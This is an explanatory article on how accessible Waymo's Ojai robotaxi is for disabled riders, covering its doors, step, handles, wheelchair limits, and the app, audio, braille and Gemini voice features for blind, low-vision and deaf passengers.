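# Accessibility of Waymo's Ojai robotaxi for disabled riders

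## What is the Ojai, and what does a taxi without a driver change for a disabled rider?

The Ojai, pronounced "oh-hi", is an electric minivan that Waymo operates as a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself with no human driver in the car. Waymo is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The van seats four passengers. Zeekr, an arm of the Chinese car group Geely, builds it in China, and Waymo installs the self-driving system at its factory in Mesa, Arizona, according to Smart Cities Dive. The van was called the Zeekr RT until Waymo renamed it.

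The Ojai is Waymo's first purpose-built robotaxi, meaning it was designed from the start for driverless taxi service. Waymo's older robotaxis are consumer cars, Jaguar I-PACEs, retrofitted with sensors and computers. The Ojai has sliding doors, a flat floor, a low step-in height (the height from the ground to the vehicle floor at the door), braille labels and a handle built into the seat. Although it is purpose-built, it still has a steering wheel, unlike the robotaxis of Amazon's company Zoox, and people who have to stay seated in a wheelchair cannot ride in it.

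### From the Geely agreement to December 2026

Waymo and Geely announced their partnership in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). To run the Ojai van as a paid taxi in California, Waymo then needed permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads, approved the Ojai on 21 November 2025. Waymo submitted *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) on 28 January 2026 to request permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether a company may charge passengers.

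Waymo submitted a Passenger Safety Plan with the request. In such a plan, a company must explain, among other things, how customers will safely identify, enter and leave the right vehicle, and how its safety measures will work for passengers with limited mobility, impaired vision or other disabilities. In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for more detail on how it keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protects riders when the service breaks down. They approved the plan on 14 August, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

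Waymo employees had been taking driverless trips in the Ojai for months when the company published *Same Driver, new vehicle* on 28 May 2026. The announcement offered free rides to selected riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, starting "in the coming weeks". Waymo was starting with around 100 Ojais, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). Members of the public first rode in the Ojai in June.

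Waymo said it offered free rides in the Ojai to get feedback. In California, it also could not yet charge for them, Ars Technica (2026) reported in July, although it still charged for rides in its Jaguars. Ojai rides were also free in Phoenix, where California's regulators had no authority.

The free period ended in August. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in the three cities on the 19th, five days after the Commission's approval. A spokesperson called this the start of commercial operations, according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station. About 300 Ojais were in commercial service by then, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

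Waymo had named Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego as the next cities for the Ojai. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo began public service in San Diego, Denver and Tampa on 1 September, bringing it to 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo also runs another vehicle, so service in a new city does not necessarily include the Ojai. A photograph in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) shows an Ojai parked in San Diego's Balboa Park on 20 August.

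The number of Ojais in December 2026 is harder to establish. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole fleet. That total does not separate Ojais from Jaguars, and the most recent fleet-wide figure for the Ojai alone seems to be 300, from August. On 7 October, the blogger Mario Herger counted 102 Ojais and about 98 Jaguars at a single San Francisco depot (*Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, Herger, 2026), but a depot in one of the three launch cities is a poor guide to the national fleet.

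Jaguars still made up most of the fleet in July, according to Ars Technica, so for now a disabled person who hails a Waymo may well get one. The app shows a picture of the vehicle model for each trip. Waymo plans a much larger fleet. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relayed a report that the company wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026.

The ride in December is an ordinary paid trip. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide in November after its cars drove into closed lanes, and California has banned the cars from its freeways. A trip across Los Angeles therefore takes surface streets in any Waymo vehicle.

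### The driver's other jobs

Taxi drivers help passengers in many ways besides driving, and a disabled passenger may need more of this help than most. The table lists these tasks and what does each one in an Ojai, according to Waymo's filing and launch announcement.

| What a human driver can do | What does it in an Ojai | What this leaves to the rider |
|---|---|---|
| Find the passenger at the kerb | Software: walking directions in the app, and a horn or chime that the rider can set off | Getting to the van |
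| Open the door | Vehicle design: a sliding door with a button, which becomes active when the rider unlocks the van | Finding and pressing the button |
| Guide a passenger to the door and seat | Remote staff, in part: an agent can look through the van's cameras and give directions | Finding the seat, by touch if need be |
| Lift or steady a passenger | Vehicle design, in part: low step, flat floor, handle | All the lifting |
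| Fold a wheelchair or walker and stow it | Nothing | The whole task, alone or with a companion |
| Fasten an occupied wheelchair to the floor | Nothing: the van does not carry one | Booking a different vehicle |
| Talk: answer questions, explain a delay, change the destination | Software and remote staff: screens, recorded speech, phone and chat | Knowing how to ask |

Software and remote staff can take over most of what a driver did by speaking or pointing, but not what the driver did by hand. A better-designed van reduces that physical work, and the passenger or someone travelling with them has to do the rest.

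The remote staff are Waymo's Rider Support team, who work around the clock and help riders by phone, chat or the car's speakers. Waymo says they typically answer within 60 seconds. An agent can delay the van's departure for a rider who is having trouble reaching it, order another Waymo if a trip is cut short, or call the emergency services, but no agent is at the kerb. Waymo also has a Roadside Assistance team that travels to its cars, but the filing describes its work as helping the vehicle, such as retrieving it after a collision, not helping a passenger who cannot manage the step.

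A driver can also notice that a passenger has sat down awkwardly or looks lost, and can help without being asked. Waymo provides some of this in the Ojai. Sensors detect an unfastened seat belt, and an agent may then speak to the rider. An agent who sees what looks like a medical emergency can call an ambulance. For most other problems, the rider has to ask for help, which requires being able to reach and use a phone or a screen.

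Removing the driver also helps some disabled riders, because there is no driver to refuse a guide dog. Waymo does not ask for advance notice or paperwork for a service animal, and it allows extra time to settle the animal before the trip starts.

### Riders with different needs

What a passenger gains or loses depends on the disability, and plenty of people have more than one.

Much of the help a driver gave blind and low-vision riders was information, such as which car was theirs, which side the door was on and whether they had arrived. These riders commonly use the app through a screen reader, software that speaks what is on a screen, such as VoiceOver on iPhone or TalkBack on Android. Waymo regularly tests its app with both. The Foundation Fighting Blindness, the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired and the National Federation of the Blind of California all wrote to the California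 Public Utilities Commission in favour of the January request. Judging by their names, none of the 29 supporters on the Commission's list is an organisation of wheelchair users, although Waymo says it works with United Spinal Bay Area and a spinal cord injury foundation.

A deaf passenger no longer has to make themselves understood to a hearing driver, but they still have difficulty with anything the van or its remote staff communicate by sound. They can contact Rider Support by chat instead of by phone. But agents also speak through the car's speakers, for instance about seat belts, and a deaf rider will miss the message unless it also appears on a screen.

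Riders who walk with difficulty, including many older people and people who use canes, crutches or walkers, need a short walk to the van, a low step and something to hold. The app has a setting that keeps the walk short, even when this means a longer drive, and it warns riders before they book if the walk will be long. Passengers can ask for a different pickup point, much as they could ask a human driver to pull up closer, but the Ojai has no driver to offer an arm.

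The filing offers the least to riders with cognitive disabilities, such as an intellectual disability, dementia or the effects of a brain injury. Waymo lists the Arc San Francisco and chapters of Best Buddies, which both work with people with intellectual disabilities, among its partners, but it doesn't present any accessibility feature in the filing as meant specifically for riders with cognitive disabilities. Some general features could help them, such as the van greeting the passenger by first name when the door opens and the safety video that plays on the first trip. A predictable ride with no stranger in the front seat may suit some of these riders very well. But without a driver, a rider who becomes confused during the trip or gets out at the wrong place may have no one nearby to help.

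Some wheelchair users can transfer, meaning move from a wheelchair to a car seat, alone or with help, and others cannot. A rider who can transfer can use an Ojai if they can manage the move without a driver's help and someone can then fold the chair and lift it into the van. A rider who can get into the seat alone may still have no way to load the chair once seated. If the van breaks down and Rider Support sends a replacement, the rider has to transfer out of the first van and into the second, and someone has to move the chair too.

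Other wheelchair users cannot transfer, or cannot do so safely. Many of them use a complex power wheelchair, a heavy motorised chair that is fitted to its user, does not fold, and often cannot be left by the user. Passengers who cannot transfer need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV), which has a ramp or lift and carries people seated in their wheelchairs. They also need securement, which means fastening the wheelchair to the vehicle floor and belting in its user. In a conventional WAV, the driver does this. For these passengers, Waymo's app can book a conventional WAV in some of its service areas, which a partner company operates with a human driver.

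The usual public alternative is paratransit, a door-to-door service for disabled people that riders usually have to book at least a day ahead. A robotaxi that comes on demand would be a large improvement for anyone able to board it. People who cannot board still share the road with it. San Diego's transit agency protested to the Commission that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses, trolleys and paratransit vans, citing the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 as an example. Commission staff set the protest aside, saying that the Department of Motor Vehicles oversees the safe operation of the cars on public roads.

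## How do the doors, floor, step and handles help a person get in and out?

The Ojai removes most of the pulling and some of the climbing involved in getting into a car. It helps less with turning round, sitting down and fastening the belt. Riders have a handle for these, which Waymo has described only briefly.

### Opening the door

The Ojai's door opens with a button, so a rider does not have to grip a handle, pull the door and step back to let it swing, as on an ordinary car. Gripping is hard with arthritic fingers, and stepping backwards on crutches can cause a fall. The button activates when the rider uses the app or when the van detects a rider nearby, according to Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan.

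The van unlocks automatically when it detects the rider's phone over Bluetooth, so the rider doesn't have to hold the phone. Waymo (2024) introduced this feature with shoppers and parents in mind, but someone with a crutch in each hand has the same problem as someone carrying two grocery bags. If the phone and the van fail to connect, the rider can use the unlock button in the app. Either way, the rider briefly needs a free hand to press the button on the van.

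The Ojai's doors evidently slide open, though descriptions of them differ. Waymo calls them "elevator-like", and Smart Cities Dive calls them wide and sliding. After a ride in May, Lee and Jetha (2026) wrote in *Waymo Launches Spacious Ojai Robotaxi in Major Cities. We Tested It* that the doors open "carriage-style", which would normally suggest hinges, but they compared them to the doors on Zoox's robotaxi, which slide apart.

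A sliding door needs very little room beside the van, so someone with a walker can stand close to the opening while the door moves. Someone transferring from a wheelchair can park the chair beside the seat, where a hinged door would get in the way. The door also can't swing into a cyclist's path, although the passenger can still step into it. But some people lean on an open hinged door as they lower themselves into a car, and a sliding door doesn't give them that support.

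How the door closes is less clear. A button suggests that a motor opens the door, but Waymo's plan does not describe the mechanism. On Waymo's existing cars, passengers closed the doors themselves and sometimes forgot. *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (Min, 2026) reports that the company began paying gig workers to shut them, because a Waymo cannot drive on with a door ajar. Autoblog's *Waymo’s Robotaxis Can’t Close Their Own Doors* relayed a statement from Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash that future Waymo vehicles would close their own doors, but Waymo gave no date. The Ojai, then in employee trials, would be the obvious vehicle to have this feature, but Waymo's May launch announcement did not mention self-closing doors.

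Automatic closing would help a seated rider who can't lean out to reach the door, and a rider with a walker who would otherwise have to turn back to close it. A rider who needs a full minute in the doorway would want to know before booking how long the door stays open, and whether it reverses when it touches a walker, a trailing foot or a dog.

If a door won't close, the van presumably stays where it is until someone comes, and the rider has to move to another vehicle. If a door won't open, a rider with limited strength or reach may not be able to climb across to the other side. Waymo's *First Responders* page has a separate emergency guide to the Ojai for fire crews and police. In the parts of the Passenger Safety Plan about boarding and leaving, Waymo does not tell riders how to open a stuck door by hand.

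### The step and the floor

Lamps on the van light the ground beside it, and the cabin lights come on automatically at pickup and dropoff, which helps riders see where to put a foot or a cane. A low step up into the van helps people with stiff joints, weak legs or poor balance because they bend less at the hip and knee and spend less time balanced on one leg. It also makes boarding easier for an older guide dog.

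Waymo says the floor inside is completely flat, as do Lee and Jetha. Many cars have a raised door sill or a hump down the middle, and a person who shuffles, drags one foot or wears a leg brace can catch a toe on either. On a flat floor, a rider can slide their feet across instead of lifting them, and a cane tip or walker wheels stay level. Someone who transfers from a wheelchair and lifts each leg in by hand has less lifting to do.

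The rear seats also have about a foot more legroom than those in Waymo's Jaguar, according to Lee and Jetha. A guide dog can probably lie at its owner's feet in that space, and a rider whose knee doesn't bend can stretch the leg out.

Waymo gives no height for the "low" step in its announcement or its plan, and nobody seems to have published an independent measurement. "Low" might mean lower than the step on an SUV, on most minivans or only on Waymo's previous car. Riders who can only manage steps up to a certain height need a measurement to know whether they can get in.

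The height a rider has to climb also depends on where the van stops. For example, if the floor were 15 inches above the road and the kerb 6 inches high (both numbers are invented), a rider stepping straight from the kerb would climb 9 inches. If the van stopped a stride away from the kerb, the same rider would have to step down 6 inches and then climb 15, which could keep someone with bad knees from riding at all.

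Other missing measurements matter as much as the step. The width of the door opening determines whether a person can turn round in it with a walker, and its height determines how far they must duck. A person transferring sideways from a wheelchair has to lift themselves less if the seat is close to the wheelchair's height, and has to cross a wider gap if the seat is farther from the edge of the floor. A low, flat floor does not solve either problem, and in a roomy van the gap could be larger than in a small car.

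New Mobility News' *Zeekr and Waymo showcase their robotaxi*, from early in the van's history, gives a wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) of 2,700 to 3,300 millimetres. That range covers all the vehicles Zeekr can build on the same platform, and it doesn't indicate the size of the Ojai's doorway.

### One handle or several?

Waymo's launch announcement mentions one handhold, a "seat-integrated handle" for extra support when getting in or out. *Waymo starts public rides with new Ojai robotaxi* (Quartz and Awan, 2026) repeats that wording, but Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* and Smart Cities Dive both list "grab bars".

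The plural probably came from Waymo too. Smart Cities Dive attributes its list of accessibility features to the company and quotes a Waymo spokesperson on easier cleaning, faster charging and modular repairs. Electrek makes the same points in nearly the same words, so both outlets were likely working from the same press material. InsideEVs puts the braille and the screen reader inside the seat handles, which looks like a misreading of Waymo's sentence, where braille, screen-reader compatibility and the handle are listed one after another.

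First-hand accounts don't settle the matter. Lee and Jetha describe the legroom, screens and trunk in some detail but don't mention a handle or bar, and neither does the reporter who rode in an Ojai for the Times of San Diego (2026). Electrek describes a Waymo press photograph of a rider with a white cane at the vehicle but doesn't mention a bar. The evidence supports at least one handle, attached to a seat. If several seats have one, both phrases could be accurate. Separate bars beside the door are possible but unconfirmed.

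The location of a handle matters because a rider needs support first to step up and then to turn and lower into the seat. A bar at the edge of the doorway would let them steady themselves before lifting a foot. A handle on the seat should be most useful for sitting down, but a person with poor balance may have to lean into the van to reach it, which is a problem if leaning makes them fall.

The side the handle is on also matters to someone with weakness on one side after a stroke, who can pull with only one arm. A handle within reach of the good arm on the way in may be on the wrong side on the way out, when the person is facing the other way. A second handle would solve this, so the difference between "handle" and "bars" matters to these riders.

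### Sitting down and belting in

Riders can take any seat except the driver's, according to Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so an adult who finds the front easier can sit there. They may also use the physical seat controls and set their preferred legroom in the app before the car arrives, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. These instructions cover Waymo's service in general, and Waymo does not specify which of the Ojai's seats move or how far.

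The trip begins when the rider taps a start button on a screen or in the app, which helps people who need time to sit down, catch their breath and get a cane or dog into place.

The seat belt is harder to use because the rider has to reach back over a shoulder, pull the strap across and push the buckle in. These movements can be difficult for a person with a frozen shoulder, a tremor or the use of only one hand. A taxi driver might have fastened the belt for them, but in the Ojai the rider gets only reminders and instructions.

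When the Times of San Diego reporter fumbled with the seat belt, the Ojai stopped until it sensed that the belt was fastened. This protects riders who need more time, but those who can't fasten the belt at all need to bring someone who can.

### Walkers, luggage and folded wheelchairs

The Ojai's luggage space holds more than it appears to. Lee and Jetha brought six suitcases. They fit two checked bags upright in the trunk with two carry-ons stacked on top, and put the other two in the passenger row. Lee, who is 5 feet 10 inches tall, sat with a suitcase in front of his legs and had room to spare. A folded walker could probably fit there too, within its owner's reach.

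A folded wheelchair is bulkier and has to go in the trunk. Waymo's help page about seating limits the trunk load to 200 pounds (91 kg) and the size of a folded wheelchair to 42 by 12.5 by 36 inches (107 by 32 by 91 cm). Waymo's *Trunk capacity* page gives the same limits. Neither page mentions the Ojai, so Waymo may have written the limits for an earlier car.

Waymo told Lee and Jetha that the Ojai's trunk space is similar to the Jaguar's. If so, a chair within the published limits should also fit in an Ojai. But a suitcase test is a weak guide to whether a wheelchair will fit, because wheelchairs are longer than most suitcases and have parts that stick out. A rider whose chair is close to the limit would be wise to check with Rider Support first.

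Riders have to go to the back of the vehicle to load the trunk. Waymo instructs them to press a release button above the licence plate, put their belongings in and press another button under the sill to close the trunk. At the destination, the trunk opens automatically after the rider gets out.

Riders can get out before unloading suitcases from the back, but a wheelchair user needs the chair before they can get out. A companion has to leave the van first, fetch the chair from the back, unfold it and bring it to the door. Someone who can walk a few steps while holding the side of the van might manage alone, but most full-time wheelchair users could not.

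### Getting out

Getting out is harder than getting in for many people. They have to push themselves up from the seat, which takes more leg strength than sitting down, and then step down onto a surface they may not see well. The flat floor lets them bring both feet to the edge before standing, and the low step shortens the drop.

The van gives riders some protection from traffic as they get out. If a cyclist, scooter or other road user is approaching as the rider opens the door, the van warns the rider with a sound and an on-screen message. A symbol on all four sides of the rooftop sensor shows people nearby that someone is getting out. These warnings are useful to a slow-moving rider, who spends longer in the doorway than most drivers and cyclists expect.

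The van may stop where a tree, a high kerb or broken pavement outside the door makes it hard to step out. A rider can press "Pull ahead" on the screen, then accept or refuse the next spot offered. This lets a person who can't walk far avoid a bad kerb without cancelling the trip, though the next spot may be further from the entrance they want.

Taking a long time to get out should not cause trouble in itself. After the San Diego ride, the reporter stayed in the van for a few minutes talking to a Waymo employee, and a voice over the speakers asked if everything was all right. This was only one ride, with an employee on board, and the reporter was not struggling to stand, but a rider who needs several minutes to get up can expect a similar call.

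### From the 2021 design to the van on the road

The features that make boarding easier date from the start of the project. When Waymo announced the vehicle in 2021, it said the flat floor would make entry more accessible. It also promised a low step-in height and no B-pillar, the upright post between a car's front and rear doors. InsideEVs' *Geely Showcases SEA-M Platform Used By Waymo's Zeekr Robotaxi* described the prototype a year later.

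| | 2021 announcement | 2022 prototype | Van in service in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Post between the doors | None | None | Not described in the launch announcement |
| Passenger seats | Number not given | Five | Four |
| Seat adjustment | "Fully adjustable" | Two front seats slide on rails | Not described in the launch announcement |
| Steering wheel | To disappear "one day" | None | Present |
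| Handle for boarding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | At least one, on a seat |

Waymo did not mention the post in its launch announcement, so the van in service may or may not have one. Leaving it out would give riders a wider opening with room to turn, but only when the front and rear doors were both open. A photograph in the Times of San Diego shows an Ojai at the kerb with one passenger-side door open, so riders may often get the narrower gap. Without a post, there would also be nowhere in the middle of the opening to attach a grab bar, which could explain a handle on the seat.

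Waymo no longer advertises front seats that slide on rails, though it may have kept them. They could have cleared a large area of floor for someone turning with a walker or bringing in a dog.

The clearest loss from the prototype is passenger space at the front left. The prototype had a passenger seat there, but the Ojai has a driver's seat and steering wheel that passengers may not use. A Waymo spokesperson told Business Insider that the company could one day remove the wheel to make room for a fifth passenger.

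## How does a blind, low-vision or deaf rider find and use the van?

Blind riders use the Waymo app on their phones to book the van, find their way to it, unlock it and start the ride. The van also plays sounds and spoken announcements. Deaf riders use the same app and read text on the van's screens. Most of these features come with any Waymo car. The Ojai adds braille, new screens and a voice assistant. Waymo has explained the assistant much better than the braille.

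### One trip, from request to arrival

Say a blind woman wants to go with her guide dog from her home to a pharmacy in a shopping centre. Waymo's *Accessibility features* advises riders to choose their settings before requesting a ride, so she starts in the app's accessibility settings, using her phone's screen reader. She sets the in-car announcements to "Descriptive", the most detailed of three levels, and turns on the option to minimise walking. On its help page, Waymo promises that with this option the van will stop on the rider's side of the street, but it told California's regulators only that a stop on the opposite side becomes much less likely.

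A blind rider going to a pharmacy in a shopping centre can enter the pharmacy's name rather than the centre's. Amanda Ventura, of Waymo's public affairs team, gave this advice in Disability and Progress' *June 12, 2025-Waymo!* (2025), a radio interview about the Jaguar. A sighted rider could instead drag a pin to the right entrance on the map, which Ventura conceded is not really an accessibility feature. The app warns riders before they confirm a trip that involves a long walk.

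The app also shows a picture of the vehicle that is coming. A rider needs to know which model it is because the Ojai has a door button, while the Jaguar has handles that pop out when the car unlocks. Waymo does not say whether a screen reader will speak the model's name.

While the van is on its way, she taps "Find my pickup" and walks to the spot. Ventura said a car waits about six minutes, or less on a busy street, and the app shows a countdown. According to an earlier version of Waymo's *Hailing your trip*, the countdown stops when the rider opens the door, and a rider who misses the car may have to pay a no-show fee. If she is running late, she can ask Rider Support to hold the van.

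Once the van has arrived, a blind rider can tap "Find my car". The phone guides her with speech and vibration, first along pavements and crossings, then with a compass that gives a direction and a distance, such as 300 feet to the left. Waymo added the compass because turn-by-turn directions were too imprecise near the car (Waymo, 2022). A guide dog can steer her round obstacles, but she still has to work out which of several parked vehicles is hers.

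To find the van, a blind or low-vision rider can make it play a melody or honk its horn. The horn came first, but riders were reluctant to use it because it drew attention and might annoy people nearby. Waymo then added a melody of high electric-piano runs and bursts of bells, which people could hear and pick out from farther away. Riders can still honk the horn, but Waymo limits how often.

A blind rider follows the melody to the van and then has to find the door button by touch. Waymo does not say how high the button is, whether it stands out from the bodywork or whether it has a braille label. If she can't find it, a Rider Support agent can look through the van's cameras and direct her.

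When Sharon Giovinazzo, the blind chief executive of LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired in San Francisco, opens the door, the van plays a chime and greets her by her first name. In Waymo's *They're Connecting People to Community*, she describes hearing "hello Sharon". A rider who can't read a number plate can tell from the greeting that she isn't getting into a stranger's car.

The dog lies in the footwell, where Ventura said guide dogs usually ride. She presses "Start ride" in the app. If a rider boards but doesn't start the trip, for example because she can't find the button, Rider Support eventually calls the car.

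During the ride, announcements describe turns and give the reason when the van yields, so the rider can follow the route and notice if she has entered the wrong address. The in-car content is available in English, Spanish and Chinese and matches the phone's language, although the app supports several more languages.

If the dog becomes unwell and she wants to stop early, she can press "Pull over" in the app. The van confirms the request aloud and says it is looking for a safe spot. She can cancel if the dog recovers. An agent may call to ask whether everything is all right.

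At the shopping centre, the van warns her of an approaching cyclist or scooter with a sound as well as on the screen. Waymo does not say whether the warning tells her which side the cyclist is on. If the van detects that she has left something behind, such as her wallet, it plays a message through its outside speakers and sends a notification to her phone. She then taps "Find my destination" for walking directions to the pharmacy, or asks Rider Support to direct her.

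Apart from the door button, this trip would be much the same in a Waymo Jaguar. In Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi*, a blind user praised Waymo's melody and distance cues, but was describing Waymo's service in general rather than the Ojai.

### The problem with a touchscreen

A touchscreen is flat, so a blind person can't feel where the buttons are and may press one by accident while searching for another.

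On a touchscreen without a screen reader, the first touch counts as a command. With a phone's screen reader, the user can slide a finger over the screen to hear the name of each item, and nothing happens until they double-tap to select one.

What the Ojai's three screens show depends on how many people are riding and where they sit. A person riding alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls on the nearest screen, while the other two may show only the trip status or the music, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). This saves a sighted passenger from reaching across the cabin, but a blind passenger who learned a button's position on one trip may not find it there on the next, after sitting in a different seat or bringing a friend.

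Some controls also take more than one step to reach. Waymo says the option to pull over is under the cabin preferences in a control bar on its in-car screens. In the app, it has its own button.

A robotaxi that depends on its screens can be hard for a blind rider to start. Evinced's *Zoox, accessibility, and the curb* describes a Zoox ride in Las Vegas by Lucy Greco, a blind accessibility expert with a guide dog. The cabin had a tablet beside each of its four seats, and riders started the trip with a large illuminated button on the screen. Greco waited for spoken instructions, but none came, and she had no obvious way to find the button.

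Waymo uses speech to address part of this problem. According to a 2024 version of its help page, assistive audio will "point out in-car buttons". Google Design also describes voice feedback that tells a vision-impaired rider where to find the "start ride" button. The current help page describes the "Descriptive" level only as full narration, so it is unclear whether the Ojai gives these directions.

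The phone is the more reliable option, because its screen reader already works and its buttons stay in the same place when the rider changes seats. The table lists the methods Waymo describes for each task, some of which come from its general instructions for all its cars.

| Task | Phone app | In-car screens | Gemini voice assistant | Physical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock and open the door | Unlocks it | Not described | Not described | Button on the Ojai's door |
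| Start the ride | Yes | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| Pull over early | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Call Rider Support | Yes | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| Set the temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Choose music | Yes | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| Turn on the cabin lights | Not described | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| Lock the doors | Not described | Yes | Not described | Not described |
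| Replay the safety video | Not described | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| Adjust a seat | Legroom | Legroom | Not described | Yes |
| Open a window | Not described | Not described | Not described | Yes |

A blind rider with a working phone can therefore do the essential tasks without touching the van's screens. For three other tasks, Waymo mentions only the screens. These tasks are less important, although one is locking the doors, which a woman travelling alone at night might well want to do herself.

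Waymo's earlier Chrysler Pacifica minivans had a console with four physical buttons, for getting help, locking and unlocking the doors, pulling over and starting the ride (Fortune, 2017). A blind rider could learn their order in one trip. Waymo doesn't describe a console like this in the Ojai.

### Where is the braille?

Waymo has not said where the Ojai's braille is or what it labels. Its launch announcement promises only "embedded braille and screen-reader compatibility".

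The best clue to where the Ojai's braille is comes from an undated Waymo page, *Working to make our roads accessible and safe for everyone*. It lists, as a feature in development, braille labels for the controls that start the ride, pull the car over and call for assistance. If the Ojai has these labels, they must be on the frame of a screen or on physical buttons that Waymo has not mentioned. The braille could also be elsewhere, such as on the door button or the window controls.

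InsideEVs reports that the braille is in the seat handles, but this is probably a misreading of Waymo's sentence. A handle is a plausible place for braille, since a rider may hold one while getting in, but a label there can't show anyone where to press on a screen across the cabin.

Braille on a button can also cause trouble. In the Zoox, the only braille Greco found was on an overhead emergency button, and touching it lightly to read it placed a call to emergency support. A label beside the button would avoid this. Many blind people don't read braille, so they need speech instead.

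### What does "screen-reader compatibility" mean?

Waymo says on its help page that the app works with phone screen readers, but it makes no similar claim there about the screens in its cars.

The launch announcement is more ambiguous, because Waymo lists screen-reader compatibility among the features built into the Ojai. This could mean that the three in-car screens can read their buttons aloud, or only that a blind rider can operate the van through the app. The second reading seems more likely, since Waymo did not mention a screen reader when it presented the new screens in July.

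The spoken announcements give riders only the information Waymo has chosen in advance, so they don't replace a screen reader, which lets someone explore everything on the screen and operate it. A blind rider who wants to use the in-car screens can ask Rider Support before the trip whether this is possible.

### The Gemini voice assistant

In July 2026, Waymo announced Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for the Ojai. The Jaguar doesn't have it, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi*.

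Riders can tell Gemini to change some cabin settings, such as setting the air conditioning to 65 degrees, or ask it about the trip, the neighbourhood or Waymo itself. Waymo says they can also ask the van by voice to pull over, but that Gemini has no other control over the van's movement or route. Gemini was still in beta at launch.

It may be able to do more than Waymo's examples show. In December 2025, Jane Manchun Wong published the instructions for an unreleased version on the website wongmjane, after finding them in the code of Waymo's app. Dataconomy (2025) reported that this version could change the temperature, lighting and music, but not the volume, route, seats or windows. Waymo has not said whether the released version can control the same things.

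The main difficulty for a blind rider is turning Gemini on, which requires finding and pressing an icon on a screen. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes "hands-free control", but this starts only after the rider has pressed the icon. Waymo does not say where on the screen the icon is, though 9to5Google's *Gemini comes to Waymo for assistance and cabin controls* (2026) reports that Gemini itself appears as an overlay at the bottom.

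A spoken wake phrase, like those on home speakers, would let riders start Gemini without pressing the icon. But a microphone would have to listen throughout the trip, and Waymo describes keeping Gemini inactive until the rider presses the icon as a privacy protection.

Gemini also has no access to real-time driving data, so riders can't rely on it to explain why the van has just braked. The announcements do this better. Gemini's most useful function for a blind rider may be changing the temperature without the screen or the app. Reaching for the control is hard for someone who can't see it or lift an arm to it, though Carscoops jokes that this was never a struggle.

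### Riders with low vision

Riders with some useful sight can look for the display on the van's rooftop sensor, which shows two coloured letters. These are normally the rider's initials, and the rider can change the letters and the colour in the app. Someone who can't make out letters across a street may still recognise a bright colour. The letters appear only when the van has reached the pickup point and is ready for boarding, so they don't help anyone spot it as it approaches.

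Every Waymo car has this feature, which Waymo designed for near to medium distances. A rider who is farther away can start with the melody or the walking directions.

Waymo says the Ojai's three interior screens are large, which should help riders who have some difficulty reading a screen. But Waymo gives no text size and does not say whether riders can enlarge the text or raise the contrast. A new Calm Mode dims the screen and shows very little trip information. This could help riders whose eyes are sensitive to light, though others may find a dim screen harder to read.

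### Deaf riders

The screens in any Waymo car show the text of spoken trip updates, as well as warnings about cyclists and confirmation of a pullover, so a deaf rider should receive the same routine information as a hearing one.

Talking with a support agent is harder for a deaf rider. If an agent needs to call the car, a message appears on the screen, but Waymo does not promise captions for what the agent says. The rider can write to Rider Support in the app instead, but in an emergency, noticing the message, opening the chat and typing would take longer than answering a voice from the speakers.

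Gemini adds little for deaf riders, since Waymo describes it only as a voice assistant and mentions no way to type to it.

Deafblind riders can use neither the announcements nor the on-screen text. Their best option is probably a phone connected to a braille display, a device with pins that rise and fall to form braille. Phone screen readers can send text to these displays, and the app's walking directions include vibration. Waymo lists no feature specifically for deafblind riders.

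### When the phone is dead, or there is no phone

A person can't book an Ojai independently without a smartphone. When the host of Disability and Progress asked whether Waymo worked on the BlindShell, a phone designed for blind people, Ventura knew only of apps for iPhone and Android. Waymo's *Advocates Share What People Who Are Blind Want from Autonomous Driving Technology* records that blind advocates had already asked for a way to book without a smartphone. Waymo does not list such an option among its accessibility features.

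A dead phone causes the most trouble between booking and boarding. The rider loses the directions, the melody and the horn, and can't unlock the van by Bluetooth or in the app. The usual ways to reach Rider Support are also in the app. Unless someone nearby can help, the van will leave when the countdown ends.

If the phone dies during the ride, the van still drives to the destination. Anyone in the van, not just the account holder, can press the Support button on the screen, but a blind passenger may not find it. They can stay seated on arrival instead. Ventura said the car does not drive off if nobody opens the door, and that Rider Support calls in after about five or six minutes. Waymo mentions phone charging in its Ojai announcement but gives no details, so riders may want to bring a cable.

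A rider alone in the van is unlikely to get help just by speaking aloud. The cameras are always on, but nobody watches every ride, and the microphone is off unless Rider Support has joined, according to Ventura. Passengers hear a cue before an agent joins.

An agent who has joined can describe what the cameras show, such as a dropped cane or the direction of the pavement, but can't pick up the cane or walk the rider to a door. If the rider's phone is dead, the agent can't guide them once they have left the van and moved out of earshot. Ventura said that some of the support team had received disability training, but gave no details.

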